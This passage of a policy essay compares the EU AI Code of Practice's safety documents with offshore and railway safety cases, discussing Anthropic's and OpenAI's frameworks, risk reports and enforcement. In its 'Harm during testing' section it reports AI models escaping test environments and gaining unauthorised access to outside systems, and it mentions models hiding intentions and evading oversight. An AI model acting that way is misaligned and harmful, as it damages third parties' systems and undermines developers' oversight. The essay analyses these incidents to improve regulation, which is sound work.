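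RAIB believed that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw. This is plausible, since it would have had to state what GEST needed from the signallers and what the signallers needed from GEST. But it would presumably have been written by the same engineers whose hazard analysis had already missed the shared software. A product safety case would have helped most if it had led somebody else to ask how the screen got its information. Investigators later found so little of the original design work that the supplier had to reconstruct how its own software worked.

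The supplier and the assessor have since changed their procedures. The assessor told RAIB that it now checks more systematically that suppliers write down the assumptions a system's safety depends on.

### Frequent updates and security fixes

Corrections to railway software can take years. Hitachi, which took over Ansaldo's business, removed the cause of that type of restart in an update that went into service in March 2019, 17 months after the incident. RAIB also recommended a technical solution so that safety would no longer depend on the signallers' checks after a restart. More than four years after RAIB's report, Stewart (2024) of ORR reported in the letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that the recommendation's status was now "Closed". In the meantime, staff had to rely on extra checks.

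A slow process is often reasonable for a change that might introduce new faults, but it suits security poorly. At the imaginary junction, the security fix took five months, and an intruder could have used the weakness throughout. If the supplier issued a fix every month and the company handled each one the same way, four more would arrive before it installed the first.

The common safety method has no separate procedure for routine updates. If a company judges that a small fix is not significant, the fix does not need an independent assessment. This is quick, and sensible for one fix, but somebody has to keep track of the combined effect of twenty. The criterion on earlier changes is meant to cover that effect. However, it depends on the company's own judgement, and the person assessing the twentieth fix may know little about the first.

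Frequent updates also make reference systems less useful. Eight years without an accident is good evidence about software that stayed the same throughout, but weaker evidence if the supplier changed the code every month, since the latest version may have been in use for only a few weeks. For security, even a long record can mislead. A system may have had no break-ins because nobody tried, and a newly discovered weakness can make an unchanged system unsafe overnight.

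Commercial components add to the difficulty. GEST used an ordinary commercial database, and the makers of such products decide when to update them. EN 50129 applies only partly to off-the-shelf equipment. Its 2018 edition included a section on physical and IT security, according to the contents list published by the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2019). The newest edition, CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), remains limited to functional safety, meaning whether the system performs its safety functions correctly. Engineers must therefore connect the safety case to separate security work, and an urgent fix for either may reopen questions in the other.

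British rules and guidance on this are still developing. According to *Impact of ROGS*, ORR's 2025 review asked the industry how well the regulations cope with new technology, including AI. The review concluded that they still provide a good framework but asked ORR to explain how existing duties under ROGS and the common safety method apply to digital technology. ORR plans to publish its revised guidance by the end of 2026. In April 2026, RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* recorded a plan for another review late in the year, after an updated regulation on the method is released.

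The 2025 review recommended ending the requirement for mainline operators to send ORR annual safety reports. Under the EU text of Regulation 402/2013, those reports include a summary of the operator's decisions about which changes were significant. Without them or a replacement, ORR would have to rely more on inspections to find out whether operators were treating too many software updates as minor.

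Engineers can reduce the conflict by separating the parts that need frequent fixes from the parts that control the trains. At the junction, the company could put a security gateway between the maintenance link and the interlocking, and update the gateway weekly without touching the software that moves the points. It would then have to show that no fault in the gateway could change or block a safety-critical message. On the Cambrian line, the designers also relied on two functions being separate, but nobody had checked that they were.

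## How AI companies have used the two documents, 2025 to 2026

After the Cambrian incident, RAIB could read the supplier's documents and show which requirement was missing. An outsider cannot check an AI model in the same way, because developers send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office and do not have to publish them. Companies publish a great deal about risk, but mostly under other names and partly to comply with other laws, so it takes some work to match what they publish to the Code's two documents.

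### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It gave no reason for the lower number.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it had announced in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It must therefore show in another way that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

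Many of the smaller Signatories probably do not have to write a Model Report, because they have no model in the systemic-risk category. Some companies that did not sign have a safety framework anyway. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table that compares eight developers' policies with the Code's measures, lists one for Meta, dated July 2025, and none for the three Chinese companies. Meta can rewrite its framework without telling the AI Office, although it still has the four duties in Article 55 for any model in the systemic-risk category.

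### What an outsider cannot judge

Under Measure 10.2, the public gets summaries at most. A developer could accurately state in a summary that its new model is below the cyber tier, with an appropriate safety margin, whether the model succeeded in 20 or 39 per cent of the exercises, and whether the testers spent an afternoon or a month trying to get the best out of it. A reader would want to know both details before relying on the model's safety.

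The reader also cannot easily compare two developers. If both report that their models are below the second tier, the models could be about equally capable, or one developer could have set its tier much higher. The AI Office can check this because it has both Frameworks.

A reader can gauge how much a company has made public by looking for its acceptance criteria, the argument that a model meets them, the evidence, and the decision to proceed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough to make this worthwhile.

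### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has two company-level documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, is voluntary. Anthropic published the second, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 because California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks. On its website, Anthropic describes the second document as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

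The Compliance Framework looks more like the Code's Framework than the Responsible Scaling Policy does. It sorts models into tiers by capability and covers all four risks that every Signatory must assess. The Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation. However, Anthropic's description of the Compliance Framework does not mention the Code, so it is unclear whether the published document is also meant as the summary under Measure 10.2.

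In 2025 Anthropic described the Code's Frameworks as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy and the Frameworks have since diverged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic had issued four more versions by July.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The rewritten policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

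That may be right about the total risk from AI, but Measure 4.2 of the Code concerns the developer's own model. A developer could be much more careful than its competitors and still have a model with unacceptable risks. The AI Office's guidance of July 2026 largely rules out arguments based on what others have released. Anthropic's policy allows such an argument if the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board, approve the Risk Report that relies on it. The policy is voluntary, so the guidance does not apply to it directly, but it would apply to a similar clause in Anthropic's Framework under the Code.

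The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for better security and safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though the company accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Outsiders can check progress against the goals, but a missed goal would not by itself stop a release.

### Risk Reports cover several models

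Anthropic puts most of its argument about risk in a *Risk Report*, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models publicly available on a given date. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

A Risk Report has to give evidence and mitigations for each model, so its content is unit-level, but it covers many units at once. Anthropic does not publish one with every release. For each new model family it publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities, limitations and test results. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must also publish an analysis of how that model changes the risks.

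Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the position as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The system card for Opus 5 included a section on how the model changed the analysis in the most recent Risk Report. On the day of release, a reader who wanted the whole argument for Opus 5 therefore had to read an earlier Risk Report and adjust it using the system card.

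Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September with a joint system card. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as "low" and referred to its August Risk Report, which predates the models' release, for the reasons. The card also contains new evidence, such as the finding that both models match or exceed the earlier Mythos 5 in hacking tests.

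This saves repetition when several models share the same safeguards. But somebody has to check that the shared part still applies, much as a railway must check that a supplier's generic safety case suits its own junction. For example, if Mythos 5.1 were better than earlier models at hiding its intentions, an argument that relied on monitoring might need revision even though the monitoring had not changed.

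### Who decides at Anthropic, and on what test

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards, except when the argument relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

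Each report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic devoted part of a chapter in its February 2026 report to the benefits of its operating as a leading AI company. The Model Report must instead explain why the risks are acceptable under criteria the developer has already set. A company might conclude that a serious risk is worth taking because its research will make later models safer. That could be a good reason to proceed, but it would not show that the model's risk was below the company's own limit.

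The Risk Reports, however, contain some things that the Code does not require a developer to publish, including a review of where Anthropic's practice departed from what it had described. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic relies on such filters, among other protections, to stop people using its models to make weapons. The lapse resembles the case of the freight company's untrained drivers, in that the plan was reasonable but the company did not follow it everywhere.

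The same report discussed "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared more powerful than Mythos, the company's most capable model on offer. The Code would not require a Model Report for a separate model that never reaches the market, so in this respect the voluntary report covers more than the Code requires.

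### OpenAI's public summary

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* specifically for the Code. The document is the public summary of OpenAI's Framework and also serves as its framework under the Californian law. When OpenAI announced the document on 28 May 2026, it said that an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

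The acceptance criteria begin with three tiers for each of three risks. For cyberattacks, a first-tier model helps about as much as public sources do, or gives some technical assistance with known methods. A second-tier model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important weaknesses. A third-tier model does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help.

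These descriptions are understandable, but they do not show where one tier ends and the next begins. OpenAI has set in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but the summary does not include them. It also does not specify how much remaining risk OpenAI would accept at each tier or which safeguards it would require.

The gap is larger for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk, because the summary describes no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for something like an election campaign run by fake accounts, which might be easier to recognise in real use than in a laboratory. But manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires tiers. The public cannot tell whether the full Framework has tiers that the summary leaves out or OpenAI has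 not yet met this requirement.

OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" in which test scores are not decisive. It also takes account of the views of expert testers and outside consultants, and of the quality of the tests themselves. In the earlier example of a criminal who plans an attack and leaves the tedious parts to the model, a sensible person could notice the danger that the tests missed. But the more a decision depends on judgement, the less a reader can predict from the Framework how the company will treat its next model. OpenAI reduces this problem a little by consistently treating a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out.

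The argument that a particular model meets the criteria belongs in its Model Report. OpenAI says it uses the report to document the results of its risk assessment, why the risks are acceptable, and what might invalidate that conclusion. It publishes some of the details in system cards, which give the public part of the evidence, but the AI Office should find the whole argument in the Model Report.

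An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether to proceed. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The summary refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail about who approves a release. An outsider therefore needs at least the summary, the Preparedness Framework and the model's system card to follow one release.

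OpenAI also limits the scope of the summary to models it has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model will get round human oversight, "in some cases internally". Measure 4.2 of the Code is broader, since it covers decisions about developing and using a model as well as releasing it. OpenAI's full Framework may cover these decisions, but the summary gives outsiders little reason to think so.

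### What outside reviewers have found

The most useful independent assessment is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions. Its own research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. For example, if twenty engineers all say a model could not replace a junior colleague, they may be right, but they may also have tried it only on tasks they expected it to do badly.

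METR gave no numerical score. Its criticism shows that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion, not that the conclusion was false. A good reader of a safety case looks for this sort of fault. The review applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not establish whether Anthropic made a better argument for later models.

Other assessments compare companies' documents with the Code. The Future of Life Institute's tables do this measure by measure for governance, risk identification and mitigation. They date from November 2025 and use an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the third draft of the Code, so its comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Such comparisons can show that a company has no policy on a subject,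 but not whether it follows the policies it has or whether the tests behind a particular release were any good.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took a more favourable view of the 186-page August report. He had been sceptical of Risk Reports but found that this one contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He says his approval assumes that Anthropic had not left out the worst of it.

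Anthropic has promised to work towards regular outside reviews of whole Risk Reports. For now, it must obtain one if the Trust asks. It must also obtain one if a report covers a model that passes its threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their comments, although a review that the Trust requests can be private. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. This makes them more independent than an offshore verifier, whom the operator chooses, but they cannot stop a release.

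### Harm during testing

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes it as a benchmark model, meaning one that OpenAI was testing. The harm came from the testing and did not depend on any customer using the model.

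The Code's requirements at that moment depend on whether the model was already on the EU market. If it was not, OpenAI did not yet have to provide a Model Report. It would still have needed a Framework because of its other models, and Measure 4.2 would have allowed it to continue development only if it found the risks acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that the Code also calls for safety mitigations throughout a model's life. A developer could therefore break its commitments during testing, when the AI Office would have no document about that model to check for the mistake.

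If the model was already on the market, a Model Report should have existed, and the break-in might well have undermined its justification. OpenAI's summary gives a serious incident as an example of when the company would update a Model Report. The update would have come after the harm, but it could have helped prevent another incident.

In either case, the Commission could not yet have enforced these duties. Going by the dates in a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI disclosed the failure on 21 July, twelve days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

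In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also described three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. An outside evaluator's test environment should have been sealed but was wrongly configured, so the models could reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute then reported a fourth incident from its own tests, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

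An AI company cannot dismiss such events on the grounds that customers never get the unprotected version. The Code requires it to consider versions with few or no safeguards when it assesses risk. The company also has to show that tests are safe in the evaluator's environment. Filtering customers' requests does not show that a model is safe when a tester has removed the filter.

According to the congressional letter, Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking through its test records only after OpenAI's disclosure. The duty to update a Model Report starts only when the developer has reasonable grounds to think the justification has failed, and a developer with poor monitoring may not have those grounds until long after the failure.

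The incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August. It explained in the September system card that the disclosures had made it more uncertain. One advantage of a report on several models is that Anthropic could revise its view of all of them together. With separate Model Reports, it would have had to decide which reports each incident affected.

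### Safety cases for training runs

A document due at release can come too late to prevent harm of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs, in which the company would make its safety argument while it is still building the model.

Such a safety case would have to rely on different evidence. Nobody can test the finished model before training starts, so the developer would have to forecast its abilities from smaller or earlier models. But the developer could test the computers' isolation directly and decide in advance which results would make it stop. In July's incident, the most useful claim to check would have been that a model could not get from the test environment to anybody else's systems. An engineer could have tried to disprove it before the first test, even without knowing exactly how capable the model would be.

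Anthropic has moved in a similar direction without using the term much. In its industry-wide recommendations, it asks developers for a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, rather than a fixed list of safeguards. For models that might sabotage important work, the argument could at first rest on the models' limited abilities. As the models improve, the developer would also need evidence from monitoring, access restrictions and tests of how they behave.

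Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. That is close to acceptance in the offshore sense. It would also remove a weakness of the present system, in which the developer decides whether its own argument is convincing.

Anthropic's own commitment is narrower. If it has or will soon have a model that passes its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment if necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It remains free to pause in other circumstances. Offshore, an operator cannot start operating a platform without an accepted safety case, regardless of what its competitors are doing.

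### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers and require them to take corrective steps, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to be more common than large fines in the first year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

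The first requests for information went out later that month. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but now it expected companies to have their documents ready.

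Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq describes two sets of requests and links the figure of 30 to the set on copyright and training data. Those companies had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right, in which case far fewer companies received the safety questions. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

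The AI Office can also learn about problems from people outside the Commission. An engineer who knows that a company skipped a test can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool. A business that builds on another company's model can complain if it suspects the developer has broken its duties. But the general complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so a member of the public who finds a contradiction between two system cards cannot use it to challenge the developer's risk assessment.

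Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. She argues that access is necessary, but that the AI Office would still be enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers choose what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public list of the types of choice involved, which would make those choices visible without forcing every company to choose the same way.

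Outside evaluators rarely examine a developer's general rule about which risks are acceptable, so this would be useful there. If one company stopped testing after two weeks without finding a dangerous ability and another continued for two months, readers could ask the first company why it stopped sooner. They would still need the test results to judge whether two weeks was enough.

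## Does the division of labour match?

The Code and offshore law both require a company to write one document about itself and another about each model or installation, and the documents cover many of the same subjects. The two regimes differ more in who makes the decisions. An AI developer writes its own acceptance criteria, applies them to its own model and approves the result. On an oil platform or a railway, somebody outside the company makes at least one of those decisions. These differences come from how the rules were written, so rewriting the rules could remove them.

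| | The Code | Offshore | Rail operators | Rail technical systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the acceptance criteria** | Each developer, in its Framework | The law | Mostly the law, through safety targets, rules and technical specifications | The law, which allows three ways to show that a risk is acceptable |
| **Where the company makes its argument** | In the Framework for the criteria, and in the Model Report for the model | In the installation's safety case, which also covers management | In the application for a safety certificate | In the system's safety case and the risk assessment for the change |
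| **Who approves each document, and when** | The developer approves both. The AI Office receives the Framework within five business days of its confirmation, and the Model Report by launch or up to 15 business days later | The authority accepts the safety case before operation. It judges the company-level documents only as part of that decision | ORR issues the certificate before trains run | The railway company declares that it has controlled the risks. Some systems also need the authority's authorisation before use |
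| **Independent checking** | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | A verifier examines safety-critical parts throughout the installation's life | ORR inspects | An assessment body examines each significant change |
| **Response to change** | The developer updates the Model Report, before release if it chose to make the change | The authority must accept material changes first | ORR must amend the certificate before a substantial change. Other major changes need only a notice | The company repeats the assessment if it judges the change significant |
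| **Routine review** | Framework every 12 months; Model Report every six months for the most capable models | At least every five years | Certificate lasts at most five years | No fixed interval |
| **Sanction** | Fines and corrective measures under the AI Act | Suspension, prohibition, fines, and up to two years in prison | Enforcement orders, prosecution, and revocation if a breach creates a significant risk | Refusal of authorisation where the system needs one; enforcement against the railway company |

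The Code is closer to the railway rules on making changes than to offshore law. A railway company that installs new signalling decides for itself whether the change is significant, chooses how to show that the risks are acceptable, and signs its own declaration. The assessment body can object but cannot stop the company from going ahead. The Code gives an AI developer much the same freedom.

But the railway company could not manage its track unless ORR had accepted its safety management system. On the mainline railway, the regulator always makes a decision about the company and sometimes another about the equipment. Offshore, the regulator makes one decision about each installation, and that decision also covers the company's management. The Code does not provide for a regulator's decision at either level.

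### Where the rules match

Both sets of company-level rules deal with safety culture. Under Schedule 2 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, duty holders are to reward people who report accidents and near misses, and to work effectively with elected safety representatives. Measure 8.3 of the Code gives examples of what a healthy culture might include, such as incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers act on. The offshore wording is firmer because duty holders must follow Schedule 2 when preparing their policy and management system, while the Code's examples are only illustrative. The Code also has no equivalent of the elected representatives.

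A Model Report and an offshore safety case each contain a justification for a particular model or installation, but both regimes let a company cover several in one document. An AI developer can decide to do this itself, whereas an offshore operator needs the authority's approval.

Both regimes also require a revision after a material change. They differ more when the risk has risen but nothing has gone wrong yet. Under regulation 29 of the offshore rules, if an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the duty holder must reduce that risk, if necessary by stopping the activity. It must tell the authority within 24 hours of taking those measures.

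Suppose instead that a developer discovers a reliable way round its filter for questions about biological weapons, but sees no sign that anyone has used it. The developer may have to restrict the model, and it must update the Model Report within a reasonable time. But the Code's short reporting deadlines, such as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, apply only to incidents. The AI Office might therefore learn of the weakness several weeks after the developer did.

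The last match is that Appendix 2 of the Code and Regulation 402/2013 both allow comparison with a reference, but this has opposite effects on independent checking. When a railway company uses a reference system for a significant change, the assessment body examines whether the comparison is sound. An AI developer that shows its model is "similarly safe or safer" no longer needs outside evaluators for that risk. It must justify the comparison in the Model Report, but nobody independent has to check it before launch.

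A redraft could fix this without adding much work. Outside evaluators would only have to examine the developer's reasons for thinking that the old results still apply to the new model, rather than repeat every test on it.

### Does a Model Report amount to a safety case?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, considers how AI companies could use safety cases voluntarily and how governments could use them in regulation. It contrasts safety cases with a less structured approach, in which a company shares separate pieces of evidence or information.

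By that test, a Model Report falls somewhere in between. The developer must supply a detailed justification and a great deal of evidence, but the Code does not require it to show which evidence supports which claim. The developer could attach forty test results to three pages of argument and leave the reader to connect them. The Code as it stands would also allow the developer to submit a proper safety case as its Model Report.

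Buhl and colleagues point out that risk assessment for frontier AI is still new and so prone to error. This is a good reason to prefer the more structured version, since a reader can find a mistake more easily when the developer has written out each step. They also acknowledge that it takes extra work, because the company must keep the relevant information and organise it into an explicit argument. For a large developer, that work is probably small compared with the work of running the tests.

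Another paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, compares AI companies' voluntary safety policies with established risk management. It finds three serious deficiencies: the companies had no well-defined risk tolerance, did not assess risks in even roughly quantitative terms, and did not identify risks systematically. The paper appeared before the final Code, but its three criticisms are a useful test of what the Code added:

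- **Identifying risks.** The Code largely deals with this criticism. Developers must follow a structured process that starts from five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and must always include the four specified risks.
- **Estimating risks.** Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a qualitative score such as "moderate" is enough. A developer could therefore follow the Code and still be open to this criticism.
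- **Defining a tolerance.** Developers must set measurable tiers, but they define those tiers by what a model can do. They may add estimates of risk but do not have to. "The model succeeds in half the hacking exercises" is measurable, yet it does not specify how much harm the company would tolerate.

The Framework is harder to classify than the Model Report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' published policies, defines a Framework as a corporate policy that outlines risk management practices and justifies how they keep risk at acceptable levels. The outline resembles a description of a management system, but the justification belongs in a safety argument.

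METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. A developer that followed it would produce something quite like the management system document that offshore law requires, although, of these three subjects, Measure 1.1 expressly requires only responsibilities.

CSET describes the Safety and Security chapter as a comprehensive risk management process and as a minimum standard that goes far beyond industry practice at the time. The Code can be a large improvement on AI companies' earlier policies and still require less than an oil company has to provide.

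Buhl and Campos and their colleagues wrote before the Code was final, so applying their ideas to it requires interpretation. The four mismatches below are also interpretations, based on comparing the wording of the rules rather than on a published study.

### The developer writes the acceptance criteria

Offshore, the law sets the test for an acceptable risk. On the mainline railway, a company's management system must help the whole railway achieve *common safety targets*, according to *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (2006), ORR's consolidated text of ROGS. These targets are minimum safety levels for all or part of the railway, and ORR assesses whether the railway meets them. Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk in its Framework.

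The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. An offshore operator must still judge whether the cost of another fire pump would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it may judge badly, but it cannot change that test to get a more convenient answer.

Suppose a developer sets its cyber tier at a 50 per cent success rate in the hacking exercises, with a margin of 10 points, and its new model scores 45 per cent, which is within the margin. The developer could add safeguards, or it could raise the tier to 65 per cent and explain that recent research shows the exercises are easier than real attacks. The research might be right, but the people evaluating it want to release the model and already know which conclusion would allow them to.

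The Code provides some protection here, because the developer has to justify the new tier and explain the change to the AI Office. A change just before a launch would look suspicious. Still, the AI Office might have only a few days to notice it, and the new tier would apply in the meantime.

A redraft could have the AI Office set a minimum criterion for each of the four specified risks and let developers adopt stricter ones. Developers could help write the minimum criteria, much as regulation 32 of the offshore rules requires every duty holder to help prepare standards and guidance on best practice. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs a taskforce in which the Signatories already discuss how to apply the Code, and they could do this work there.

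The AI Office could even begin without a redraft, by issuing more guidance like its restriction on marginal-risk clauses.

### Nobody has to show that the Framework works for the model

An offshore safety case must demonstrate that the duty holder's management system is adequate. The Model Report has no equivalent duty towards the Framework.

Suppose a Framework says that staff will review every conversation flagged by the developer's filter within a day. The team can review 2,000 conversations a day, which is enough for the current model. The next model is much more popular, and the filter flags 5,000 a day. After two weeks, 42,000 conversations are waiting, and the team would need three weeks to clear them even if no more arrived. The Framework's procedure is the same but no longer works. An offshore operator would have had to address the same problem in its safety case, as when the new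 gas module needed more maintenance than the existing team could do.

The Code covers this example indirectly. Reviewing conversations is a safety mitigation, and the Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires the Model Report to describe all safety mitigations, including their limitations and how they meet the Code's standard. A careful developer would therefore report the backlog or, preferably, hire more reviewers before launch.

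The gap is wider for arrangements that make the assessment trustworthy but do not directly reduce the risk. For example, the people who test a model need enough authority to delay its release. The Model Report must describe what access and resources the testers had, and how the company decided to proceed. But the developer does not have to argue that those arrangements were adequate for this model, so a reader might learn that the testers had four weeks but not that they had asked for eight.

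The yearly Framework assessment under Measure 1.3 is a partial answer, and it happens much more often than the five-yearly review of an offshore safety case. But it covers the Framework as a whole, so it could miss a problem with one model, and the AI Office may never see the assessment.

The older regimes make such findings easier for a regulator to see. Offshore, the duty holder must keep each audit report for three years, both on the installation and at an address given to the authority. It must attach a statement of the main findings, the recommendations and what it plans to do about them. An inspector who visits the installation can ask for these documents. Mainline railway companies include their audit findings in the annual safety reports they still have to send to ORR.

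Two short additions would remove most of this mismatch. Measure 7.2 could require the developer to demonstrate that the Framework's processes are adequate for the model, and Measure 1.4 could require it to send the AI Office each Framework assessment. The second would add almost no work for developers, because they already have to carry out the assessment. It might make them less candid about their own failures, which is a real disadvantage, but the AI Office would probably still be better off with a somewhat guarded assessment than with none.

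### The AI Office receives documents but does not accept them

An offshore platform cannot operate until the authority accepts its safety case, even if the authority is slow. When the authority needs more information before it can accept the case, the duty holder must provide it and make any necessary changes. A decision stays in force while the duty holder appeals against it. Delay therefore costs the duty holder money, which gives it a strong reason to submit a clear and complete safety case.

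Under the Code, delay at the AI Office benefits the developer. If 15 Model Reports arrived in a month and the Office had time to read only ten properly, all 15 models would still go on sale, and people would use five of them before anyone at the Office had examined the argument for their safety. If models needed the Office's acceptance, those five would stay off the market until someone had read their reports.

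Acceptance also gives other people a chance to object. When a railway company applies for a certificate, it must inform the recognised trade unions, the bodies that represent passengers and the company whose track it will use, and ORR must consider their comments. A drivers' union might know, for example, that the training described in the application lasts an afternoon. The Code has no such stage, although a developer must state in its Framework whether outsiders influence its decisions.

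The main reply is that the Commission has strong powers under the AI Act itself. It can demand documents, evaluate models and, under Article 93, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer that does not comply. Developers therefore have a good reason to take their Model Reports seriously even if nobody approves the reports.

These powers make the lack of acceptance much less serious, but they do not replace acceptance. The Commission has to notice a problem, gather evidence and decide to act, while the model stays available. With acceptance, the company has to convince the regulator first. The difference matters most for irreversible harm. A recall could stop further misuse of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it could not take back instructions already copied.

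A second reply is that a regulator should not approve anything in a field that changes so quickly. The Code's recitals describe the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and encourage developers to find better ones. If the AI Office had accepted a testing method in January, a developer might hesitate to replace it in June, because the replacement would need another decision, which could delay an improvement to safety. Developers also release models far more often than oil companies build platforms. An offshore operator sends its safety case six months before production starts, and in that time a developer might have a newer model ready.

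This is a strong argument against detailed rules and lengthy approval of every model, but a weaker one against requiring a regulator's acceptance at all. The offshore regulations mostly set goals for much the same reason, yet the regulator still has to accept each safety case. A regulator can accept an argument that a test is good enough without requiring the company to use that test forever.

The AI Office could also accept Frameworks and leave Model Reports as they are, which would resemble the railway arrangement. Accepting Model Reports would require 180 decisions a year if 15 companies, the most the drafters expected, each launched four models a year and updated every Model Report twice. The AI Office would have only 15 Frameworks to accept, plus any important revisions.

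Those revisions could be frequent, as Anthropic's repeated changes to its voluntary policy in 2026 suggest. If a Framework changed as often and every version needed acceptance, the developer might still be waiting for a decision on one version while preparing the next. The AI Office could avoid this by requiring approval only for substantial changes, as ORR does. A new acceptance criterion could count as substantial, but renaming the safety committee would not.

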